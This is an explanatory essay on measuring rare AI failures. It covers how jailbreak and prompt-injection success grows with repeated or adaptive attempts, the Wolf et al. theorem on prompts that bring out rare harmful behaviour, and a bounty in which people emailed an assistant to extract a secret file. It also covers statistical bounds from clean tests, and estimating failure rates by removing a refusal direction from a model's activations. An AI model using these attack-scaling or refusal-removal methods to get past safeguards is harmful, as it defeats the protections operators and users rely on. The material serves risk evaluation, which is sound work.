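A target with failure probability p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. To get the average over all targets, multiply this by the height of the curve and find the area. The multiplication only changes the exponent β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the new area is B(α, β + k) by definition:

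share of targets surviving k attempts = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

The same result follows from taking one attempt at a time. The targets that survive j attempts again have a Beta distribution, with β + j in place of β, so the next attempt breaks α / (α + β + j) of them on average. This share shrinks as j grows, because the remaining targets are increasingly difficult ones. Multiplying the surviving shares gives

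β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

If α is 1, almost everything cancels and the product is β / (β + k). For other values and large k, it is close to C / kᵅ, where C is a constant that depends only on α and β. Therefore

share of targets failing within k attempts ≈ 1 − C / kᵅ

The surviving share follows a power law, falling as a fixed power of the number of attempts. With α = 0.5, halving the number of survivors takes four times as many attempts. With α = 0.16, it takes about 76 times as many. The formula thus implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although one passage in the paper states that it grows quickly. Feng and colleagues use the simple formula with the average p for a crowd that attacks random targets once each, as in the example of the 40,000 customers.

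They tested the law on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. In each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request, then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed failure rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points. That method assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail.

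The value of α also explains why the more successful of two attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to a request (α = 0.37) at first succeeded less often than a model trained to write attacks (α = 0.16). The random attack was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and within 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

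### Disputes over the curve

A Beta distribution has no targets at exactly p = 0, so under this law every target eventually fails. Feng and colleagues therefore offer a version in which some fraction of targets never fails and the curve levels off below 100%. A sampling cut-off or a filter could prevent a target from ever failing.

A small number of attempts cannot distinguish targets that never fail from targets that fail very rarely. In the invented example for Opus 4.5, 37% of targets never failed. Suppose instead that half of the targets fail on 9% of attempts, a fifth on 1% and the remaining 30% on one in 10,000. The share of targets that fail at least once would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 32.5% after ten and 63.0% after 100, which is also close to the published results. But after 10,000 attempts the share would be 89%, compared with 63% in the earlier example.

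The real distribution may also have the wrong shape for a Beta curve, which can pile up at both ends of its range but cannot have one peak at 1% and another at 30%. In Feng and colleagues' tests of fit, nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The researchers attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always failed, which suggests two distinct groups. For those three combinations, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points. The 6.1-point error was the largest in the experiment, but the simple formula was off by 21.6 points in the same case.

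*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across prompts. This produces fewer extremely difficult prompts than a Beta distribution, so the share of prompts that survive every attempt eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. The exponent α therefore rises slowly with the number of attempts. Biroli fitted this distribution using up to 100 attacks per prompt on open models with three to nine billion parameters, and it extrapolated well to 10,000 attacks.

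If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a short test will underestimate the effect of a long attack. Feng and colleagues' remaining errors were indeed more often underestimates. But most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which requires access to those numbers. A smaller check that changed characters in the prompt gave the same pattern.

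Other researchers have reported that the power law gives way to an exponential decline after many attempts. Biroli thinks this may only reflect the size of their prompt collections. Any finite list has a hardest prompt, and once all the others have failed, its chance of surviving falls exponentially, as it does for any single prompt.

The choice of curve matters little for predicting 1,000 attempts from 100. It matters much more for predicting a million.

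### Rates in developers' own reports

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports several results both as the share of all attempts that succeeded and as the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows these results for Opus 5 without added safeguards and with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The last column shows what the simple formula would predict if every scenario were equally difficult.

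| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Prediction at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all of them in one scenario. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that scenario and none did in the other thirteen, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any single scenario.

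A developer can also look better or worse depending on whether it reports the share of attempts that succeed or the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. In the browsing test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about four times as often as attacks on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 (3.70% against 0.93%), but they succeeded at least once in almost the same number of scenarios, 11 against 9. The number of scenarios matters more to an operator who expects many attempts on the same weak point, while the share of attempts is more relevant if most attackers will try only once.

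In a test with 14 scenarios, each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points. VentureBeat reported rates of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer. If that test also had 14 scenarios, those rates equal 11 and 8 scenarios, so the safeguards protected three.

The card compares companies' models using a set of 1,130 prompt injections in 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts and 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, failed 3.1% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. If all the injections were equally difficult, the formula would predict failure rates within 15 attempts of 7.2% for Opus 4.8 and 37.6% for Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, failed 30.4% and 43.9% of the time within 15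 attempts. Mythos 5 failed 2.6% of the time, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5's safety results as applying to Fable 5 too.

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Those would lower the attack success rates of the other models, so they cannot explain why those rates were higher. The selection of attacks might matter more, since people wrote them against particular models and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several.

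An attempt also means something different in each test. In the comparison between companies, it is one attack from a fixed collection. In the coding test, it comes from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios. In the computer test, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. In the browsing test, professional testers supplied the attacks. The table therefore doesn't show that browsing is riskier than coding.

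The definition has also changed between system cards. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported success rates for an attacker with one attempt and for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts to refine its attack. In coding, these rates were 0.3% and 10.0%, respectively.

### A theorem about prompts

So far, the attacker has mostly repeated the same kind of attempt, but an attacker might instead look for a better prompt. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that brings out a model's unwanted behaviour, however rare the behaviour is without that prompt.

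They give each sentence a score between −1, for very bad behaviour, and +1, for very good. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, a bad one with weight w and a good one with weight 1 − w. The theorem assumes that:

- w is greater than zero.
- The bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before.
- The sources remain distinguishable. As the bad source writes a text, each new sentence is more likely under the bad source than under the good one, and the logarithm of that ratio is more than d on average, however long the text already is.

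Then, for any small number ε, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/d) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof depends on how a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in that source's favour by about eᵈ. The odds start at about w to 1, so after n sentences they are about w × eᵈⁿ to 1. They reach 1 to 1 when n = ln(1/w)/d, and from then on the model mostly continues as the bad source would.

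If w is one in a billion, d is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about five sentences. If w is one in a thousand and the other values stay the same, it gives just over two. Making the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the prompt, whereas someone repeating a fixed prompt would need a million times as many attempts.

Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. If the developer puts instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to be longer, roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n replies and sends only the best one, the prompt needs a further ln(n)/d sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as text from the good source, so the attacker has to write more in total.

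The most doubtful assumption is that the sources remain distinguishable. Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources, but nothing guarantees that they will differ by a fixed amount at every sentence. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used Llama 2 (a chat model from 2023) and a copy trained to show an unwanted trait as stand-ins. For disagreeableness, the trait they tested in most detail, the estimated prompt length was about three sentences, and Llama 2 did begin to behave badly after prompts of about that length.

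They also found that d was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. Their evidence comes from two traits in one family of models.

The theorem has other limits:

- It concerns the average score of the next sentence. It does not show that a prompt can produce a complete and accurate set of harmful instructions.
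- It does not apply if training removes the behaviour altogether, so that w is zero.
- The required prompt may be longer than the model or the operator allows. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on length could work as a safeguard.
- It covers models with fixed weights that respond to text. Filters outside the model and methods that alter its internal activity are beyond its scope.

The theorem suggests that an attacker might get the retailer's assistant to try to reveal a record, but the assistant still can't reveal a record that the software never let it see.

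### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker learns from each attempt and changes the next one, so p no longer stays the same. If the attempts succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each given that all the earlier ones failed, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the chance doubles with each new attempt. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for someone who repeats the original attempt. Real attackers don't improve so regularly, but the example shows why a failure rate measured with a fixed prompt is a poor predictor of their success.

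Ordinary rewording can change p by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million samples. For the most effective paraphrase, the estimate was 19%. Someone repeating the original wording would need about 745,000 attempts for even odds of a harmful answer, but trying each paraphrase four times would give better than even odds in 100 attempts. This is one of the more extreme cases, and the estimate for the original wording is uncertain because the event is so rare, but large shifts were common in the study.

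The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that almost all confirmed jailbreaks in its tests of leading models came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. More attempts with those templates would have revealed little about the attacks that worked.

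Laboratory tests can also exaggerate what adaptive attackers achieve. Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 card that its test attackers could optimise against the exact scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. For instance, the retailer could block an account after a few suspicious requests.

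That protection is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Many of the attacks in Gray Swan's collections worked on several models, so an attacker could develop one on a different system and use it on the retailer's assistant only after it works there. The thousands of failed attempts would never appear in the retailer's logs. Anthropic also warns that a single prompt injection on a public web page can affect every AI agent that reads it. Each affected conversation would show only one attempt.

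## What a clean test shows

Suppose the retailer draws 3,000 conversations at random from its ordinary traffic, checks them all and finds no leaks. An assistant that leaks once in 10,000 conversations would pass this test 74% of the time, so the result can't show that the failure rate is zero. But an assistant that leaks once in 100 conversations would have practically no chance of passing. A clean test therefore rules out only high failure rates, and a short formula gives the cutoff.

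### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. A tester who wants 95% confidence rejects any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

upper bound at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 conversations this is 0.0998%, or about one in 1,000. The retailer handles 40,000 conversations a day, so it still can't rule out 40 leaks a day.

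The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Kaur traces this shortcut, the rule of three, to a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 40 leaks a day are an upper limit, and the true number could be anything below that, including zero. The 95% means that if the real leak rate is 0.1% or higher, at most about one in twenty tests of this size will come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant leaks less than 0.1% of the time. That probability also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test.

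The procedure only works if the tester reports every test. If ten teams each check 3,000 conversations with an assistant that leaks 0.1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one team finds nothing. A retailer that published only that team's result would mislead its customers, even though the team did nothing wrong. The bound also covers only the leaks the judge can recognise. If the judge catches 90% of all leaks, the bound rises from 40 leaks a day to 44.

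To show that leaks happen less than once a day on average, the retailer needs about 120,000 clean conversations, or three days' traffic. To show that they happen less than once a year, it needs three years of clean traffic. In general, to promise less than one expected failure in a given period, the retailer needs a clean record three times as long as that period.

### When the test finds failures

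One leak in 3,000 conversations doesn't make the test useless. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the usual method for this case in 1934. After k failures, the upper bound is the rate at which a test would produce k or fewer failures only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation is

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. With more failures, the equation has more terms, and software solves it by finding the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with α = k + 1 and β = n − k, where k is the number of failures. When k = 0, this percentile is the same bound as before.

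| Leaks in 3,000 conversations | Observed rate | Upper bound | Leaks a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 63 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 84 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 140 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 226 |

A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower end, and it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. After one leak, the interval runs from 0.0008% to 0.19%. Kaur used the two-sided interval for Claude 2's four failures in 328 prompts. With no failures, its upper end is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided bound, so anyone quoting a bound should say which one they used.

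### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound doesn't tell the retailer how strongly a clean test favours a safe assistant over an unsafe one. Kaur measures this by comparing two possible failure rates, one of them half the other. Suppose that the retailer's assistant leaks in either 0.1% or 0.05% of conversations, and that 520 test prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, produce no leaks. The worse assistant would pass with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%, and the better one with probability 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77.1%. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

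likelihood ratio = [(1 − worse rate) / (1 − better rate)]ⁿ = 0.77

The clean result multiplies the odds of having the worse assistant by 0.77. Someone who began at 50% would now be at about 44%.

Suppose that one of the 520 prompts causes a leak. The chance of exactly one failure is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵¹⁹, or 1.54. At these rates, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures. The table shows the factor by which each of Kaur's results for 520 prompts changes the odds.

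| Worse rate (the better is half) | Chance that the worse system passes | Clean sheet | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 towards the better | 6.8 towards the better |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.7 towards the better | 1.8 towards the better |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 towards the better | 1.5 towards the worse |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 towards the better | 1.95 towards the worse |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 towards the better | 1.99 towards the worse |

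A leak and a clean test are equally strong evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. When the better rate is half the worse one, the crossing rate is about 0.69/n, and at that rate the worse system has an even chance of passing. The crossing rate is 0.133% for 520 prompts and 0.023%, or about nine leaks a day, for the retailer's 3,000 conversations. Below that rate, one leak would be stronger evidence than 3,000 conversations without any.

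Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think clean benchmarks are worthless, since a clean test is the stronger evidence above the crossing rate. That is right, but her example of a 1% failure rate needs care. A system with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a result of one failure suggests a lower rate. Both results then favour the better system, though the clean test favours it more. The two results favour different systems only when the failure rate is below about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate.

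A confirmed failure also proves that the system can fail in that way, and no number of clean trials can prove that it can't.

### Prior belief and the cost of a wrong release

To get from evidence to a decision, Kaur adds the odds before the test and the costs of the two possible mistakes. The retailer should release the assistant if

chance it is the worse one × cost of a bad release ≤ chance it is the better one × cost of a needless delay

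If releasing the worse assistant does 100 times as much harm as a delay, the odds of having it must be at most 1 to 100 to justify release. Starting from even odds, the test has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure when the two possible failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

The retailer's 3,000 clean conversations favour a leak rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 4.5. If the retailer started from even odds, that would leave an 18% chance of having the worse assistant, which is too high to release it. But if months of use of a very similar assistant had already put the odds at 25 to 1 in favour of the better one, a factor of 4 would be enough. If the previous assistant had leaked often and the retailer thought the worse rate four times as likely, it would need a factor of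 400, or about 12,000 clean conversations. Two people with different starting odds can therefore disagree about whether the same clean test justifies a release without either making a mistake.

These sample sizes depend heavily on which rates are compared. If the alternative to 0.1% is 0.001% instead of 0.05%, the same 3,000 conversations shift the odds by a factor of 19.5. A real system's failure rate is also not limited to two possible values. Kaur's calculation is more useful for planning a test than for assigning an exact probability of safety afterwards.

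She also argues that some failures are too rare for any affordable benchmark. She assumes that budgets limit a benchmark to 100,000 prompts. If one possible failure rate is half the other, a clean result on that many prompts can't double the odds in favor of the lower rate when the higher rate is below about one in 72,000. The retailer has 100,000 conversations in two and a half days, but it still has to judge them.

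A skilled attacker can provide evidence with less testing. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of 9. About 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would be needed to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. But if the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of system, its failure wouldn't change the odds. A tester therefore needs to know how often the same attackers succeed against a system known to be unsafe. The retailer could find out by having the attackers target a copy of the assistant with its safeguards removed. Kaur says developers often build such comparison systems but almost never report the results.

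### Trials that resemble each other

All these formulas assume independent trials. Suppose the retailer's testers had written their 3,000 conversations from 300 templates, changing only names and products to get ten from each. If the assistant handles one conversation from a template correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so those nine add less evidence than nine unrelated conversations would.

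Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With ten conversations per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 1,579. With 25 per template and the same ρ, the effective sample size would be only 29% of the number of trials.

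Putting the effective sample size of 1,579 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.19%, or 76 leaks a day, which Kaur warns is only a rough guide. The design effect describes how much grouping increases the variance of an average, not how much it changes the chance of seeing no failures. The Clopper–Pearson method also needs a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually neither a whole number nor a count of trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of trials alongside a second bound from a model of the grouping.

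One such model, the beta-binomial, is the Beta mixture used earlier for attack targets, now applied to templates. Each template has its own failure rate, and ρ = 0.1 means that α + β = 9. The chance that all ten conversations from a template are clean is then

β/9 × (β + 1)/10 × … × (β + 9)/18

Raising this to the power of 300 gives the chance of a clean test. That chance is 5% when the average failure rate is 0.14%, or 57 leaks a day. The shortcut with the effective sample size put the ceiling a third too high. Ignoring the templates would have put it too low, at 40. If ρ were 1, the test would in effect have only 300 trials, and the ceiling would be about 400 leaks a day.

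A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because without failures there is no way to see whether failures cluster. The tester has to estimate it from other tests or assume a cautious value. Clustering can be extreme. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, all the successful attacks were in just one of the 14 scenarios.

A random sample of real conversations avoids the problem with templates, but the conversations may still depend on each other in other ways. If all 3,000 came from one afternoon, they would be weak evidence of how the system will behave after the next update to the customer database.

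### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers ran into the limits of clean tests long before language models, when aircraft makers began using software to run flight controls. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one computer would have to run for three billion hours without failure to show this, or about 342,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued against such claims in a 1991 conference paper and a 1993 journal article. The conference paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first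 failure. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

They also considered whether engineers could avoid the long wait by having three teams write separate versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the chance that two fail together is about one in 100 million per hour. But programmers can make the same mistakes, and without independence the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing by experiment that the versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. The same problem would arise if the retailer multiplied the miss rates of two filters trained on similar data.

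Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They examined testing, records of past repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice, and found that even in combination these often fell short of the required confidence by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which readers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and cheaper computers have moved it by making much longer simulated tests possible. As the tests get longer, though, errors in the simulation or in the judge become a bigger source of doubt than the number of trials.

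Testing can support more modest claims. The software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, only had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually demonstrated this by statistical testing. Demonstrating that failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, the same number as in the retailer's test.

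### Do these statistics apply to software at all?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the formulas treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of failure every time, and that most programs don't behave like this. They describe two programs whose failures could not be predicted from their long clean records. One has a counter that can't go above 65,535, so it works perfectly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. The other can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then breaks down on the next leap day.

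Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on strict development standards and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. (Tudor's company develops a formal methods tool.) They point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been destroyed because software written to the main aviation standard failed to meet its requirements.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break rules that any competent tester would follow. A tester has to define a trial, start each one from the same state and make sure that earlier trials can't affect later ones. Resetting the counter before each run would do this. If the date can affect the program, the test has to include a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it. A test without a leap day provides no evidence of how the program behaves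 on one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that 30 years without an accident is itself statistical evidence, though it is presented without a calculation. They agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion before a system enters service, but see no reason to give up statistics for systems with less extreme requirements.

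I think this reply answers the objection in principle, but even on this reply, a clean record is worth little when testers have overlooked something that affects failures.

 Testers can follow all of Ladkin's rules only for the influences they know about.

An ordinary program normally gives the same result for the same input and internal state, so chance affects only which inputs arrive. A language model that samples its output can give different results for the same prompt. As long as everything else stays fixed, repeated attempts at one prompt in new conversations are like tosses of the same biased coin, so the objection is weakest when it concerns a single prompt.

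It still applies to the mix of prompts and to anything that changes over time. A test in spring contains no Christmas gift orders. If the retailer buys a competitor and merges the customer lists, many more customers will share a name, and the old clean record won't cover those cases. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has the same problem as the program with the counter.

### Driverless cars

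Driverless cars show how these limits apply in practice. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

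That is the easiest case, since it assumes a perfect record. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so only 3.9 million miles without one would be needed to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

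By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody at the wheel, just under the 275 million. The company doesn't report deaths separately and says it still has too few miles to test them statistically. For crashes that cause a serious injury or a death, it reports a rate 95% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its percentages imply three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The equivalent of the Clopper–Pearson method for events per mile gives an upper bound of 0.029 such crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

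Waymo could show this with far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths and the difference was much larger than 20%. In three places it had no such crashes at all, and it lists the reduction in each as 100%. The rule of three shows how differently those three clean records should count:

| Area | Million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
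|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.347 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the bound is well below the human rate. In Austin it is only just below, and a two-sided interval would put it slightly above. In Atlanta, cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record.

The company did these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, supports the general direction of the results. IIHS researchers counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles.

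Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles per version. The total is good evidence about the service so far but weaker evidence about the latest version. The retailer would also have to decide whether to combine its results if it changed models halfway through its 3,000 conversations. Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so it could not have used that evidence to decide whether to start carrying them.

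### Six thousand failed attacks

A clean record is hardest to interpret when the trials are attacks. The 6,000 failed attacks mentioned earlier, reported in Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), targeted an AI assistant called Fiu. In February 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited readers of the website Hacker News to email Fiu and trick it into revealing a secret file. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions never to reveal the file.

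If these were 6,000 independent trials, the rule of three would put the success rate of such emails below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes several reasons to doubt their independence, including that one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the roughly 2,000 people counts as one trial, the bound is 0.15% per person rather than per email.

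Fiu's behavior also changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began to skip emails that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A real attacker's email would probably arrive among ordinary messages, with no such warning. The first 500 attempts match that situation more closely, but alone they give a weaker bound of 0.6%.

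Most senders tried only one message. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once, and the test gives no bound on that attacker's chance of success. He would also like to repeat the test with weaker models, which would provide the comparison Kaur asks for. If the same crowd quickly got the secret out of a weaker model, the crowd's failure against Opus 4.6 would be stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 resists such attacks.

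Despite the result, Willison advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. The same model was much more vulnerable to attacks when it operated a computer through the computer's graphical interface.

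## Estimating a very small failure rate for one prompt

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't show how far below that limit the rate is. For example, the retailer may know that the parcel question can cause a leak when the search returns two people with the same name, and want to know whether an attacker would have to ask it a thousand times or a million.

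The simplest method is to send the prompt n times and count the leaks. If each output leaks with probability p, the count averages n × p and typically varies by about √(n × p), a relative error of about 1/√(n × p). To reduce this error to 10%, the retailer needs about 100 leaks, which takes about 100/p outputs. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 10 million outputs, or 250 days of the retailer's traffic if every customer asked only this question. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one in a billion requires about 100 billion outputs.

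A rougher estimate requires fewer outputs. Sampling 3/p outputs, 300,000 in this case, gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak and will usually give an estimate within a factor of ten. But nearly all of those outputs are correct replies, which add very little information about leaks.

### Reweighting outputs from an altered model

Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The tester draws outputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose an engineer alters a copy of the assistant's model so that it leaks in 45% of its replies to the parcel question. The original probabilities below are the ones invented earlier:

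| Reply begins | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To 14 Elm" (leak) | 0.00171 | 0.40 | 0.004275 |
| "Elm Street 14" (leak) | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Anything else (no leak) | 0.99809 | 0.55 | not needed |

The weight is a reply's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Each leak counts as its weight instead of as 1, so

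estimate of p = (sum of the weights of the failing outputs) / n

If 1,000 outputs from the altered model include 390 that begin "To 14 Elm" and 55 that begin "Elm Street 14", the estimate is (390 × 0.004275 + 55 × 0.004) / 1,000, or 0.00189. The true rate is 0.00191. With 1,000 outputs, the typical error is 3.5%, compared with 72% for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 430,000 outputs to reach a typical error of 3.5%.

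The estimate is right on average for any altered model that can produce every failing output the original can, because an output's higher frequency cancels its lower weight. Its accuracy in a single test depends on which altered model the tester uses. The best one would produce only failing outputs, in the same proportions as the original model's failures. Every weight would then equal p, so one output would give the exact failure rate. But the tester would already have to know all the failures and their probabilities to build this model.

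A badly chosen altered model can give worse estimates than plain sampling. Suppose that the altered model begins with "Elm Street 14" 45% of the time and with "To 14 Elm" only once in 100,000 outputs. In 99 tests out of 100, none of the 1,000 outputs would begin "To 14 Elm", and the estimate would be about 0.0002, almost ten times too low. In the other test, a single "To 14 Elm" would have a weight of 171 and raise the estimate to about 0.17, which is 90 times too high.

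Testers usually look for this problem by checking whether a few weights are much larger than the rest. But in the 99 low results, all the leaks have exactly the same weight, so the check misses the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that healthy-looking weights can't show that the altered model covers every way of failing.

Long outputs make the weights less stable because the weight of a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 131.

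### How to make a model fail more often

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests that they had also sampled 10,000 times each. They altered a model by changing its internal activity, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the numbers for each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

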